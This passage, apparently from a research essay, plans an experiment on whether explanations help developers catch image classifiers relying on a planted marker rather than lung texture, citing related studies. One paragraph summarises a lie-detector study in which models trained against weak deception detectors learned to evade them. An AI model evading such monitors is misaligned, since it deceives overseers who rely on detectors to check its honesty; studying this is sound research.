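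The experiment would need about 90 developers in each group if half of the networks still relied on the marker when developers saw only scores, compared with 30% when they saw explanations. That many would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Several studies have used parts of this design. Adebayo and colleagues planted cues and compared people who did and didn't see explanations, but the participants only rated the networks. Viviano and colleagues corrected networks and tested them on data where the cue had reversed, but they made the corrections with an automatic penalty. Lage and colleagues used people's reactions to guide the choice of model over several rounds, but the models were decision trees that served as their own explanations.

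FAR.AI's lie-detector experiment has a similar structure, with a detector in place of the person. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the experiment's data paired truthful answers with deceptive ones, and that the simulated preferences favoured undetected deception. The researchers could therefore measure lying separately from the detector's verdicts. Training with strong detectors made the models honest. When the detectors were weak, models learned to evade them, but only if they were trained on their own fresh attempts rather than on a fixed set of answers.

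If the same holds for people, inspection should help more with the marker than with the texture, because a map can expose reliance on the marker, whereas reliance on the texture looks like attention to the lungs.
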